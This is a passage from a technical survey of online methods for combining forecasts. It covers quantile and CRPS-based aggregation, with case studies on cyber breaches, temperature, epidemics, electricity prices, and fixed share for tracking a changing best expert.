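| 0.92 | 50.9 | 41 | 54 | 0.015 | 0.103 |
| 0.95 | 31.8 | 26 | 27 | 0.146 | 0.484 |

Both methods passed Kupiec's test at every level. QAR failed the conditional coverage test at 0.92, and CQAR passed it at all three levels. QAR's one failure in six tests is weak evidence against it, because a correct method would fail at least one of six independent tests about 26% of the time.

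CQAR's success is also less complete than it looks in the table. Christoffersen's statistic is the sum of Kupiec's statistic and a statistic for independence between successive violations. Subtracting Kupiec's part gives independence p-values of 0.013 for QAR at 0.92, and 0.032 and 0.037 for CQAR at 0.90 and 0.92 (author's calculation). CQAR's violations therefore weren't independent either, but it passed the combined test because the number of violations was close to the expected number.

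Another weakness of the data is that the source gives only the day of each breach, so the experiment used random times for breaches that fell on the same day. At least 760 of the 1,602 breaches, nearly half, shared a day with another (author's count from the published figures), so their times are partly invented. This affects the highest quantiles less because they concern long gaps, but the invented gaps still enter the signal.

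In two further, more realistic tests, CQAR began with arbitrary settings and retuned them after a quarter of the test data. These tests compared it with ARMA-GARCH, a standard time-series model in which both the mean and the variance change over time, and which was refitted every 50 steps.

For the number of records lost through stolen or missing paper documents, CQAR failed both tests at the 0.90 level, with 41 violations against 58 expected, while ARMA-GARCH passed all its tests. For the time between accidental disclosures of data, ARMA-GARCH failed both tests at the 0.95 level, with 18 violations against 30 expected. CQAR passed all its tests there, but only narrowly at 0.95, where its 31 violations were close to the expected number but its conditional coverage p-value was 0.052. Neither method was clearly better overall.

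The experiments don't compare CQAR with the best θ in hindsight. A graph shows CQAR's average regret against the fitted QAR approaching zero, but the fitted QAR had also stopped updating before the test began.

### When learned weights beat a plain average

A plain average needs no past data or learning rate, yet it often forecasts as well as weights estimated from the past. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. One reason is that good weights are often nearly equal. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) cites Elliott and Liao, who showed that under realistic conditions the gain from the best weights can be small even if the forecaster knows them exactly.

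A small example under squared error shows when choosing weights improves greatly on a simple average (author's calculation). Two unbiased forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5. If one forecast's errors are typically 20% larger than the other's, the best weights give an expected squared error only 4% lower than the simple average does. If they are twice as large, the reduction is 43%, and the best weights give the worse forecast no weight. Learned weights are therefore most useful for removing bad forecasts, as happened with the boosted trees for solar power.

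The WAA's regret bound can't show whether the WAA will beat the plain average on a series of ordinary length. For wind power at the median, the best model's loss was about 1.3 per hour lower than the plain average's. Even with the best c, the bound would guarantee that the WAA beats the plain average only after about 380,000 hours, or 44 years (author's calculation). In practice, the WAA took at most seven months to do so. Evidence from other fields is therefore more useful than the bound, although much of it concerns squared error rather than pinball loss.

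Temperature forecasting provides some of the strongest evidence for learned weights. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, combined 11 forecasts at 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The pool contained three weather models, a statistically corrected version of each, and five quantiles from a corrected ensemble forecast. They ran a separate mixture for each station and each lead time, from 6 to 84 hours. The typical errors (root mean squared errors) were:

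| Method | Error in °C |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.41 |
| Best single forecast in hindsight | 1.37 |
| Method of the US National Weather Service | 1.31 |
| Exponential weights | 1.27 |
| Exponential weights with the gradient trick | 1.25 |
| Best fixed weighting in hindsight | 1.23 |

Exponential weights with the gradient trick were significantly better than the plain average for 98.7% of the combinations of station and lead time. Other algorithms, including Bernstein Online Aggregation, had an error of 1.24 °C. The gradient trick helped because the best mixture of these forecasts was much better than any one of them. The best fixed weighting had a significantly lower error than exponential weights in about 80% of the combinations, so the regret against it was positive, as the theory permits.

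Pfitzner and colleagues used a learning rate for exponential weights that depends on the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights, instead of one of the form c/√t. This lets the learner react faster when the losses vary little. Even when they based the weights on only the last 60 days, every learning method beat the plain average. However, the weights reacted too slowly to a ten-day period in Chamonix when all but two of the usually poor forecasts were too warm.

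Ballarin and colleagues found larger gains in a much shorter series. They forecast US economic growth over 48 quarters with pools of 1,000 small neural networks whose internal connections were random. The pools differed in the type of network and in the settings that varied within the pool, which gave 16 cases in all. The following are mean squared errors relative to a constant forecast equal to the past average:

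| Method | Lowest of 16 cases | Highest of 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Exponential weights, rate proportional to 1/√t | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| AdaHedge | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Follow-the-Leader | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Exponential weights with the falling rate and AdaHedge both beat the plain average in every case. AdaHedge is a version of exponential weights whose rate is ln N divided by the running total of ℓ̄_t − m_t, the gap between the ordinary and exponential averages of the experts' losses. The rate therefore stays high while that total is small. Follow-the-Leader, which puts all its weight on the expert with the lowest past loss, had the lowest error in eight cases but did worse than the plain average in two.

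The usual guarantee would have been little use for such a short series. With 1,000 experts, 48 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the WAA's best bound is 0.38 per round (author's calculation). Follow-the-Leader has no useful worst-case guarantee. Its success suggests that the same few networks stayed good for most of the period, but with only 48 squared errors, a few unusual quarters may have decided the ranking.

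For one type of network, Ballarin and colleagues also replaced a pool that had uniform settings with a more varied one. About a fifth of the networks in the varied pool made forecasts close to zero. The plain average's relative error rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while AdaHedge's fell from 0.59 to 0.48. A learner can benefit from the good networks in a mixed pool without knowing in advance which ones they are, whereas a plain average has to include the bad ones.

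### Epidemics, where the best model keeps changing

Epidemic forecasting offers less support for learned weights. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions from about 30 teams and publishes the median of their quantiles. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this unweighted median with six weighted ensembles over three seasons. Each team's weight fell exponentially as its recent loss rose, with loss measured by a score that combines pinball losses at several levels. The ensembles measured loss over the last two, four or six weeks and took either a weighted mean or a weighted median of the forecasts. No team could receive more than 30% of the weight.

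In every season, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, both for the whole country and for individual states. The best one reduced the national score by 3%, 9% and 20% in the three seasons, but it was a different method each time. The six-week weighted median was among the best in the first two seasons but scored 8% worse than the unweighted median nationally in the third. The weighted means had national scores 2.3 to 3.6 times as high as the unweighted median's in 2022–23, but all of them beat it in 2024–25.

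Choosing the best of six methods after the season gives weighting an advantage it would not have in practice, because a forecaster has to choose a method before the season starts. The weighted ensemble won 23 of all 36 comparisons (author's count). Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the better choice until one weighting method does well consistently.

Learning was hard because each season provided only 14 to 23 weeks of weighted forecasts and the best teams changed within a season. The learner also had to start again each autumn because the set of teams changed from year to year. Frutos and colleagues cite similar experience with COVID-19, where weighted ensembles did well when forecasting deaths, where forecasters' skill was stable, and less well when forecasting cases, where it was not.

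Other epidemic studies are more favourable. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, combined ten models over three COVID-19 waves in the United States. Two versions of EXP3, a form of exponential weights, were among the three methods with the lowest average score. The plain average was still competitive in several settings, and weighting improved the forecast intervals more clearly than the central forecasts. Karami and colleagues based the weights on how well each model fitted the data up to the forecast date and used final case counts, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had.

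*A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* reports that, on average over several diseases, its learned weights reduced the mean absolute error by 12% and the root mean squared error by 6% compared with equal weights. The result was slightly worse only for mumps.

The consequences of a bad forecast can still be a reason to use equal weights. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* explains that the Australian teams chose them largely because a poor forecast could have led to a poor decision.

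### Combining intervals without a track record

The learner can't learn weights if the experts have no past forecasts to compare. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) ask how it should combine their reports in that case in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*. Each of n experts has private information about an outcome between 0 and 1 and reports an interval that contains the outcome with probability α. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the interval. The learner makes one forecast, and its loss is the squared error.

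Regret here is the learner's expected loss in a single round minus that of an ideal forecaster, which sees all the experts' private information and knows exactly how it relates to the outcome. In the online game, regret instead adds up over many rounds, and the learner is compared only with the experts themselves.

The ideal forecaster can be impossible to approach. Suppose two experts each see the result of a separate coin toss, and the outcome is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. The two tosses together determine the outcome, but either one alone reveals nothing about it, so both experts always report the interval from 0 to 1. No way of combining these reports can do better than always forecasting 1/2, which has a regret of 1/4.

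Song and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an extra expert's information is worth no more when the learner already has more information. Let m be the average of the midpoints of the reported intervals. The rule with the lowest worst-case regret is then

forecast = 1/2 + η(m − 1/2),

where the weight η depends only on n and α. This rule moves the average towards the middle of the range. For four or more experts, η is (1 + nα)/(n(1 + α)) for narrow intervals and 2α for wider ones. Once α reaches 1/√n, η is zero and the rule ignores the reports.

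With ten experts, this limit is 0.32. The best intervals to ask for have α of about 0.17. η is then 0.35, so an average midpoint of 0.8 becomes a forecast of 0.60. The worst-case regret is 0.240, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 1/2 and 0.38 for the plain average of the midpoints (author's calculation from their formulas). For the 80% intervals common in surveys, no rule has lower worst-case regret than always forecasting 1/2, regardless of the number of experts. If the experts report medians, η is 1/n.

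These results don't mean that averaging is bad in practice. The ideal rival is very strong, the worst case includes elaborate ways of splitting information between experts, and Song and colleagues haven't tested the rule on data. They also assume squared error and a forecast of the mean, so the rule doesn't apply directly to forecasting a 0.9-quantile.

Over repeated rounds, a learner can learn from the outcomes how far to move the experts' average, and in which direction. It adds one expert that always forecasts A and another that always forecasts B, the ends of the outcome range, and uses the gradient version of the WAA. It then competes with every fixed weighting of the original experts and the two constants. These weightings include moving the original experts' average any distance towards any point in the range. For ten experts, adding the two constants raises the regret bound by only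 4% (author's derivation).

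## From single quantiles to whole distributions

A forecast of one quantile helps users who care about that level. Others need several levels at once, or the probability that the outcome will exceed a threshold they choose. A forecast of the whole distribution provides both. The experts and the learner then announce distribution functions, where F(u) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below u. Exponential weights still work, and with a suitable loss the regret no longer has to grow with time.

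### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common loss for such forecasts:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du.

Here 1{y ≤ u} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below u, and 0 otherwise. F(u) is the forecast probability that y ≤ u. The CRPS adds up the squared difference between the two over all thresholds u.

It is also twice the pinball loss added up over all levels. Write λ_q for the pinball loss at level q and F⁻¹(q) for the q-quantile of F. Then

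CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ λ_q(y, F⁻¹(q)) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

If F spreads its probability evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 0.7, both formulas give 0.123 (author's calculation).

The two forms agree because they integrate the same penalties in a different order (author's derivation). At threshold u and level q, the penalty is 1 − q if y ≤ u < F⁻¹(q), q if F⁻¹(q) ≤ u < y, and zero otherwise. Integrating over thresholds at a fixed level gives the pinball loss. Integrating over levels at a fixed threshold u gives half the squared error at u. If y ≤ u, only levels above F(u) contribute, and their total is (1 − F(u))²/2. If y > u, only levels up to F(u) contribute, and their total is F(u)²/2.

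### Why the CRPS is mixable when the pinball loss isn't

If a forecast puts all its probability on one value x, its CRPS is |x − y|, so the CRPS generalises the absolute error. A project description from Royal Holloway points out the odd result that the CRPS is mixable although the absolute error is not. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2019) proved that the CRPS is mixable.

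This is because the learner has more forecasts to choose from. Suppose again that the outcome is 0 or 1, and two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1. Any single number has an absolute error of at least 1/2 on one of the outcomes, but a distribution that gives each value a probability of 1/2 has a CRPS of 1/4 on both. In general, a distribution that gives 1 a probability of p has a loss of p² if the outcome is 0 and (1 − p)² if it is 1. This is the squared error for a yes-or-no event, a loss that is mixable for learning rates up to 2.

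V'yugin and Trunov apply the Aggregating Algorithm for squared error at every threshold. For outcomes in [A, B], with v_t(i) as the normalised weight of expert i, the learner announces

F_t(u) = 1/2 − (1/4) ln [Σ_i v_t(i) exp(−2F_{t,i}(u)²) / Σ_i v_t(i) exp(−2(1 − F_{t,i}(u))²)].

After seeing the outcome, it multiplies each expert's weight by

exp(−(2/(B − A)) CRPS(F_{t,i}, y_t)).

The formula gives probabilities somewhat closer to 1/2 than the weighted average does. For example, if two equally weighted experts give probabilities of 0 and 0.8 at a threshold, the average is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.453 (author's calculation).

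The proof divides [A, B] into d equal steps and treats the forecast as d separate probabilities. At each threshold, mixability gives the usual inequality between the learner's loss and the exponential average of the experts' losses. Because the same expert weights must be used at every threshold, the proof combines the d inequalities with Hölder's inequality, which divides the learning rate by d. Each threshold's loss has weight (B − A)/d in the CRPS, which multiplies the rate by d/(B − A). The factors of d cancel, leaving a rate of 2/(B − A) for every d, and therefore also in the limit as d goes to infinity.

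The regret bound follows as for any mixable loss:

R_T(i) ≤ ((B − A)/2) ln N for every T and every expert i.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, this is the same bound as for squared error, so it is again 0.55 for three experts. The learner can instead announce the plain weighted average of the distribution functions, with a learning rate four times lower, but the bound then rises to 2(B − A) ln N, or 2.2 in this example.

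V'yugin and Trunov tested both rules on hourly electricity demand with 21 experts, most of them trained on a particular season or time of day. The special formula did slightly better than the weighted average in every experiment. Both rules improved when each expert counted fully only under conditions like those in its training data.

A constant regret bound for the CRPS doesn't give a constant regret bound at any single quantile level. In the coin-tossing example, where every expert forecasts 0 or 1 at random, a learner that always gives both values a probability of 1/2 has a CRPS of 0.25 per round, against about 0.5 for the experts. At the median, its regret against the luckiest expert grows like √T. Its gains at other levels more than make up for this, because it forecasts 0 at low levels and 1 at high levels, while each expert forecasts the same value at every level (author's derivation).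 The CRPS bound therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee for a user who needs only the 0.9-quantile.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The WAA averages the experts' quantiles, while V'yugin and Trunov's plain weighted average combines their probabilities, which can give a very different result. For example, suppose two equally trusted normal forecasts have standard deviation 1 and are centred at 0 and 10. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with peaks at 0 and 10 and almost nothing in between. Averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 5, as narrow as the original two. The 0.9-quantile is 10.8 when the probabilities are averaged and 6.3 when the quantiles are.

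Which is better depends on why the experts disagree. The table gives the CRPS for two possible outcomes (author's calculation).

| Outcome | Average of the two experts | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.83 | 2.62 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 0.23 |

Averaging probabilities does better when one expert is right and the other wrong, because it leaves some probability on each expert's forecast, but averaging quantiles does much better when their errors offset each other. Neither method can do worse than the experts' average. Averaging probabilities improves on that average by 2.22 whatever the outcome, since the improvement depends only on how much the two distributions differ.

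Only averaging probabilities or using the special formula has a constant regret bound. If every expert forecasts a single value with certainty, averaging their quantiles gives another single value. The CRPS then equals the absolute error, so the regret can again be forced up to order √T (author's derivation).

### Separate weights for each level

Averaging quantiles has another advantage, which is that the weights can vary with the level. One model may be good in the middle of the distribution and another in the tails. Berrisch and Ziel therefore give expert i a weight w_i(q) that depends on q, and forecast

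F⁻¹(q) = Σ_i w_i(q) F_i⁻¹(q).

Using the same weights at all quantile levels is a special case of using level-specific weights, so the best level-specific weights in hindsight are at least as good as the best constant ones. They are strictly better unless a single set of weights is best at every level.

One of their simulations shows the difference between varying the weights by quantile level and keeping them constant. The outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One expert forecasts a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the other forecasts one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Giving the first expert a weight of 0.63 at the 0.1 level, 0.75 at the median and 0.81 at the 0.9 level, with corresponding weights at the levels in between, reproduces the true distribution exactly. A constant weight of 0.75 gets the median right but makes the standard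 deviation 1.25 (author's calculation).

The larger choice also means more weights to learn from the same data. Berrisch and Ziel use Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), which gives each expert its own learning rate. Leaving out a constant factor and a correction for sudden large scores, it works as follows at each level q:

1. Compute r_t(i) = s_t(γ_t − γ_t(i)), where s_t is the slope of the pinball loss at the learner's forecast, as in the gradient trick. A positive value counts in the expert's favour.
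2. Add r_t(i)² to a running total V_t(i), and keep an estimate E_t(i) of how large the scores can be.
3. Set the expert's learning rate η_t(i) to √(ln(1/p_i)/V_t(i)) or 1/(2E_t(i)), whichever is smaller.
4. Credit the expert with r_t(i)(1 − η_t(i)r_t(i)).
5. Make its weight proportional to p_i η_t(i) exp(η_t(i) × total credit).

The squared term in step 4 penalizes erratic performance. Suppose one expert scores 0.1 in every round and another alternates between 0.5 and −0.3. Both average 0.1, but V grows 17 times as fast for the second expert, so its learning rate is about a quarter of the first one's (author's calculation).

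If the density of the outcomes stays above a positive constant, BOA matches the fast rate of Gaillard and Wintenberger's algorithm against the best expert at each quantile level. Its excess expected loss over the best fixed weighting is of order √T, up to a factor of ln ln T. For this second bound, Berrisch and Ziel need only a mild condition on the variance of the scores.

Weights learned separately at 99 quantile levels vary erratically from one level to the next because of noise, so Berrisch and Ziel smooth them in two ways. The first builds each expert's weight curve from a few smooth pieces, which leaves fewer numbers to learn. The second learns all 99 weights and, after each update, replaces the curve with a nearby one that has less slope and curvature. A constant λ sets the strength of this smoothing, and a very large λ makes the weights the same at all levels. The learner chooses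 λ by past performance. In the simulation, both methods beat unsmoothed weights with 32, 128 and 512 observations.

### Emission allowances and electricity prices

Berrisch and Ziel tested the method on daily prices of European emission allowances from 2013 to 2020. They combined five models and scored 1,841 forecasts of the log price. The table gives the difference in CRPS from a plain average, in units of 0.0001, and the p-value of a test of whether the method beats that average.

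| Method | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BOA, separate weights with penalised smoothing | −0.182 | 0.039 |
| BOA, separate weights without smoothing | −0.170 | 0.055 |
| BOA, same weights at all levels | −0.118 | 0.146 |
| Best single model | −0.037 | 0.406 |
| Quantile regression on the last 30 days, separate weights | 3.482 | above 0.999 |

The order is what the theory suggests, but the differences are tiny. If daily price changes have a standard deviation of about 3%, a good forecast has an average CRPS of about 0.017, so the best method improved on the plain average by roughly 0.1% (author's estimate). Only three of the 28 combinations of method and smoothing beat the plain average at the 5% significance level. The learned weights did reflect a real pattern, since the best single model was strong at low quantile levels and ordinary at high ones, and BOA gave it most of the weight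 only at low levels.

The gain was clearer for electricity. Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, let the weights vary by quantile level and hour, and smoothed them across both. This gave a significantly lower CRPS than equal weights for the next day's 24 hourly prices. The method combines only the forecasts for each hour and leaves the dependence between hours unchanged.

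### When quantiles cross

Using separate weights at each quantile level can produce an impossible forecast, in which the quantiles cross. Suppose one expert forecasts 10 for the 0.8-quantile and 11 for the 0.9-quantile, while another forecasts 14 and 15. If the learner follows the second expert at 0.8 and the first at 0.9, it forecasts 14 and 11, so its 0.8-quantile is above its 0.9-quantile. This can't happen if the learner uses the same non-negative weights at every level, provided that no expert's own quantiles cross.

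Sorting the forecasts, here into 11 and 14, removes the crossing. Berrisch and Ziel recommend always sorting, because it never increases the total pinball loss. Swapping two crossed forecasts lowers the total by the difference between the levels times the distance between the forecasts, whatever the outcome (author's derivation). Here the reduction is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Sorting can still raise the loss at a single level. If the outcome is 12, it lowers the total loss from 1.3 to 1.0 but raises the loss at the 0.8 level from 0.4 to 0.8.

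### Distributions from linear formulas

The experts can give point forecasts instead of distributions. In *Competitive Online Regression under Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan (2019) combine the point forecasts of infinitely many linear formulas into a distribution function. They bound a discounted loss, in which older rounds count for less, as Chernov and Zhdanov had done for linear formulas under squared error. On synthetic data and solar power data, the method came close to the best quantile regression in hindsight and sometimes beat it.

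A point forecast x′θ can be treated as a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x′θ. For such forecasts, the probability that V'yugin and Trunov's formula gives at any threshold depends only on the share of weight on forecasts at or below that threshold. A share of 10% gives a probability of 0.146, and a share of 50% gives 0.5 (author's calculation).

Without discounting, WAAQR's proof carries over with the constant learning rate 2/(B − A). The learner's total CRPS exceeds the total absolute error of any formula θ by at most

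((B − A)/2) (a‖θ‖₁ + n ln(1 + 2TX/(a(B − A)))).

For two coefficients, 10,000 rounds and a = X = B − A = ‖θ‖₁ = 1, this is 10.4, while WAAQR's bound for a single quantile is 1,123 (author's derivation).

The comparison is easier for the learner, however, because a point forecast is a poor forecast of a distribution. If the outcomes scatter normally around the best formula, the formula's average absolute error is 41% higher than the CRPS of the correct distribution. A learner could therefore match the formula's score and still be far from the correct distribution. This is probably what happens without discounting, since the weights gather around one formula over time and the forecast distribution shrinks towards a single point. Discounting keeps the weights spread out, but nothing ensures that their spread matches that of the outcomes (author's observation).

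### AdaWeather and the best fixed mixture

V'yugin and Trunov's bound compares the learner with single experts, but a mixture of experts is often much better than any one of them. *Online learning with the Continuous Ranked Probability Score for ensemble forecasting* (Thorey, Mallet and Baudin, 2017) had already used online learning to weight ensemble members by CRPS. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves a logarithmic regret bound against the best fixed mixture in hindsight.

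Their method treats every weighting p of the N forecasts as an expert, with the distribution function Σ_i p_i F_i, and gives all weightings equal prior density. It then applies the mixing formula from V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, with integrals for sums. The regret against the best fixed weighting is at most

((B − A)(N − 1)/2) ln T + C,

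where C doesn't depend on T.

The proof uses the familiar argument about a small region around the best weighting. The CRPS of a mixture is a quadratic function of its weights, so Dhanuka and colleagues can bound how fast the total loss rises away from the best weighting. Weightings within a distance of order 1/T of it have a total loss at most B − A higher. Their share of the prior is of order T^(−(N−1)), and its logarithm gives the (N − 1) ln T term. If the slope of the total loss is zero at the best weighting, as it usually is when every expert has a positive weight, a larger region stays within the same loss limit and the factor 1/2 becomes 1/4. For two experts that always forecast 0 and 1, this matches the best possible rate.

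The integrals have no simple formula, so Dhanuka and colleagues draw 1,000 random weightings before the first round and keep a running total of each one's CRPS. This takes far less computation than WAAQR's sampler because the learner never has to re-score past rounds.

They tested the method on forecasts of air temperature over India in 2024 and 2025, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The pool contained five ensemble systems, some based on physics and some on machine learning. In one version, they added a sixth expert, a neural network trained on data from 2019 to 2022 to weight the five systems by location and lead time.

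| Method | Average CRPS in kelvins |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.699 |
| Best single system | 0.583 |
| Neural network alone | 0.541 |
| Exponential weights on single systems | 0.537 |
| AdaWeather's mixture of mixtures | 0.515 |
| The same with the neural network as an expert | 0.503 |

The full method's CRPS was 14% lower than the best single system's and 28% lower than equal weights'. Three of the five systems had a CRPS above 1, so much of the gain over equal weights came from giving bad forecasts little weight. Adding the trained network lowered the CRPS by another 2%, which suggests that the past data contained patterns that the online weights alone missed.

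The comparison with ordinary exponential weights is less reliable. That baseline uses the plain weighted average and a different learning rate, so the 4% difference doesn't isolate the effect of competing with mixtures. The baseline also performs inconsistently, clearly beating equal weights over India as a whole but doing worse in all ten cities for which Dhanuka and colleagues report separate results.

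The theorem explains little of this success. Its logarithmic term for five systems and 731 daily forecasts allows a regret of about 1.1 kelvins per day, twice the average CRPS, if temperatures can range over 60 kelvins (author's calculation). The published algorithm uses a learning rate of 2, but the theorem requires 2/(B − A). The learner therefore reacted to past losses much more strongly than the theorem allows, unless the code first rescales temperatures to an interval of length 1 (author's observation).

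### One forecast for many losses

The CRPS gives every threshold the same importance, but some thresholds matter more to users than others. Suppose a hospital has 500 beds for a disease. Preparing for a surge costs €1 million, and a surge without preparation costs €10 million. Preparing needlessly wastes €1 million, while failing to prepare for a surge costs €9 million more than preparing would have. The hospital should therefore prepare if the 0.9-quantile of demand is above 500. This hospital only needs the forecast to be on the right side of 500, since it would make the same decision whether the forecast was 510 or 900.

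In *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) look for a single forecast that serves all such users. A loss for quantiles is proper if forecasting the true quantiles minimises its expected value. An omnipredictor has low regret under every proper loss in a large class, even though the best expert may differ from loss to loss.

The class is infinite, but under mild conditions every proper loss for a set of quantiles is a weighted sum of elementary losses. For a threshold θ and a level q, the elementary loss is 1 − q if y ≤ θ < γ, q if γ ≤ θ < y, and zero otherwise. These losses connect the two forms of the CRPS, and the hospital's loss is the one with θ = 500, multiplied by €10 million. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally. A learner with low regret in every elementary loss therefore also has low regret in weighted sums of these losses.

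Kim and colleagues round forecasts and outcomes to a grid with m steps, which leaves m thresholds. With K levels and N experts, there are mKN combinations of threshold, level and expert. The algorithm gives each combination a weight that rises exponentially with the learner's regret against that expert on the elementary loss for that threshold and level. It then chooses the forecast that minimises the weighted regret for the worst possible next outcome.

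The forecast has to be random, because an elementary loss depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast is on. As in the simple prediction game, an opponent who knew the side in advance could always choose the other. At each level the learner randomizes only between at most two nearby values, which stay within the range of the experts' forecasts, and the quantiles never cross. Running the algorithm separately at each level and sorting the results wouldn't work as well, because sorting can increase some proper losses. In the earlier example of crossing, a user who cared only about the 0.8 level was worse off after sorting.

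For losses of at most 1 and the best learning rate, the expected regret per round is at most

4√(ln(mKN)/T).

This is the usual √T rate for the total regret, with only a logarithmic increase for covering every loss at once. But the constant is large. With 500 thresholds, 23 levels, 18 experts and 127 rounds, the bound on the average regret per round is 1.24, even though no loss can exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 only after about 19,600 rounds (author's calculation).

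Those numbers match the smallest of Kim and colleagues' tests. They combined 18 research groups' forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 hospital admissions from December 2020 to June 2023, one to four weeks ahead. They compared the omnipredictor with two ensembles that researchers built during the pandemic, and with exponential weights run separately on the pinball loss at each quantile level.

Nationally, the omnipredictor had a lower worst-case regret over elementary losses than both pandemic ensembles, especially at longer horizons. Exponential weights did about as well. In the individual states, the omnipredictor was slightly better than exponential weights on this measure and much better on pinball loss three and four weeks ahead. The pinball result is surprising because exponential weights target that loss directly.

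The state results use the learning rate that worked best in hindsight for each method and measure, which a forecaster wouldn't have known. In the national data, the omnipredictor still matched or beat the pandemic ensembles when it used the rate that the theory recommends.

The guarantee covers only bounded losses that depend on a finite set of quantiles. This excludes, for example, the logarithmic loss, which is unbounded and requires a forecast density.

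## When the best forecaster changes or losses have no known limit

The regret bounds so far compare the learner with one expert, or one fixed mixture, over the whole game. This is a weak standard if the best expert changes, as it did within the influenza seasons. The bounds also assume a limit on how far apart the experts' losses can be, and for some data no such limit is known. Both problems have remedies, but most have some disadvantage when conditions turn out to be stable.

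### A lead that takes 100 rounds to lose

Let q = 0.5 and let outcomes lie in [0, 2]. Expert A always forecasts 0 and expert B always forecasts 2. The outcome is 0 for the first 100 rounds and 2 for the next 900, so each wrong forecast has a loss of 1 (author's construction).

After round 100, A's total loss is 100 lower than B's. Exponential weights depend only on total losses, so A keeps more weight than B until their totals are equal. With the best constant, c = 1.67, the WAA's loss is 1.1 in the first 100 rounds, 94.5 in the next 100 and 6.3 after that, or 102 in total. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because the weights become equal only in round 201, whatever the rate.

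This doesn't violate the regret bound. B loses 100 over the whole game, so the learner's regret against the better expert is only 2. But a forecaster who followed A for 100 rounds and then switched to B would have lost nothing. The delay also grows with A's lead, so if A had been right for 10,000 rounds, the learner would have needed another 10,000 to turn to B.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the learner with sequences of experts. Such a sequence follows one expert for a while, then another, and makes m switches in all. Their remedy, called fixed share, returns a little weight to every expert in each round. In the form used by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, it has a constant learning rate η and a share α between 0 and 1. After each outcome, the learner does the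 following:

1. Multiply each weight v_t(i) by exp(−ηℓ_t(i)) and divide by the total, which gives u_t(i).
2. Set v_{t+1}(i) = (1 − α)u_t(i) + α/N.

No weight can now fall below α/N. With α = 0, the method is ordinary exponential weights.

The bound follows from treating each sequence of experts as an expert in its own right. Imagine drawing a sequence at random. The first expert is equally likely to be any of the N. Before each later round, the draw keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks again from all N. A given sequence with m switches then has probability at least

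(1/N) (α/N)^m (1 − α)^(T−1−m).

Fixed share makes the same forecasts as exponential weights over all N^T sequences with these initial weights, but it stores only N numbers. The usual bound for a constant rate, with this probability as the initial weight, gives a regret of at most

(1/η) [(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηL²T/8.

The best share is α = m/(T − 1), about one switch per T/m rounds. With the best η as well, the bound is at most

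L √((T/2) [(m + 1) ln N + m ln(eT/m)]).

The proof needs only a convex, bounded loss, so it covers the pinball loss. For three experts, L = 0.9 and 5,000 rounds, the bound is 154 for one switch and 306 for five. With more than 12 switches it exceeds 450, a bound that a constant forecast of the right value already guarantees at q = 0.9 (author's calculation). For mixable losses the term with L² disappears, so under squared error the bound for five switches is only 23.

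In the two-expert example, tuning for one switch in 1,000 rounds gives α = 0.001 and η = 0.273. With this η but no sharing, B's weight after 100 rounds would be about one in 700 billion. With sharing, it is 0.002 and can reach one half by round 122. The learner's total loss is 26 instead of 102.

Fixed share can also limit regret over short periods. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' 2012 paper shows that, if α and η are tuned for windows of τ rounds, regret against the best expert in any window of that length or shorter is at most L√((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). With two experts, L = 1 and τ = 100, this bound is about 18. The WAA's regret against B in rounds 101 to 200 was 94.5.

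If the best expert never changes, sharing keeps moving weight to worse experts. Each of them adds about α/(Nη) to the learner's loss per round, however bad it is, because the learner removes weight faster from worse experts (author's derivation). If α stays constant, this added loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) also observes for logarithmic loss. The guarantee worsens by more than the loss does. If no switch occurs in 5,000 rounds, the bound is 173 for a learner tuned for five switches and 47 for one tuned for none. Most of the difference comes from the higher learning rate (author's calculation).

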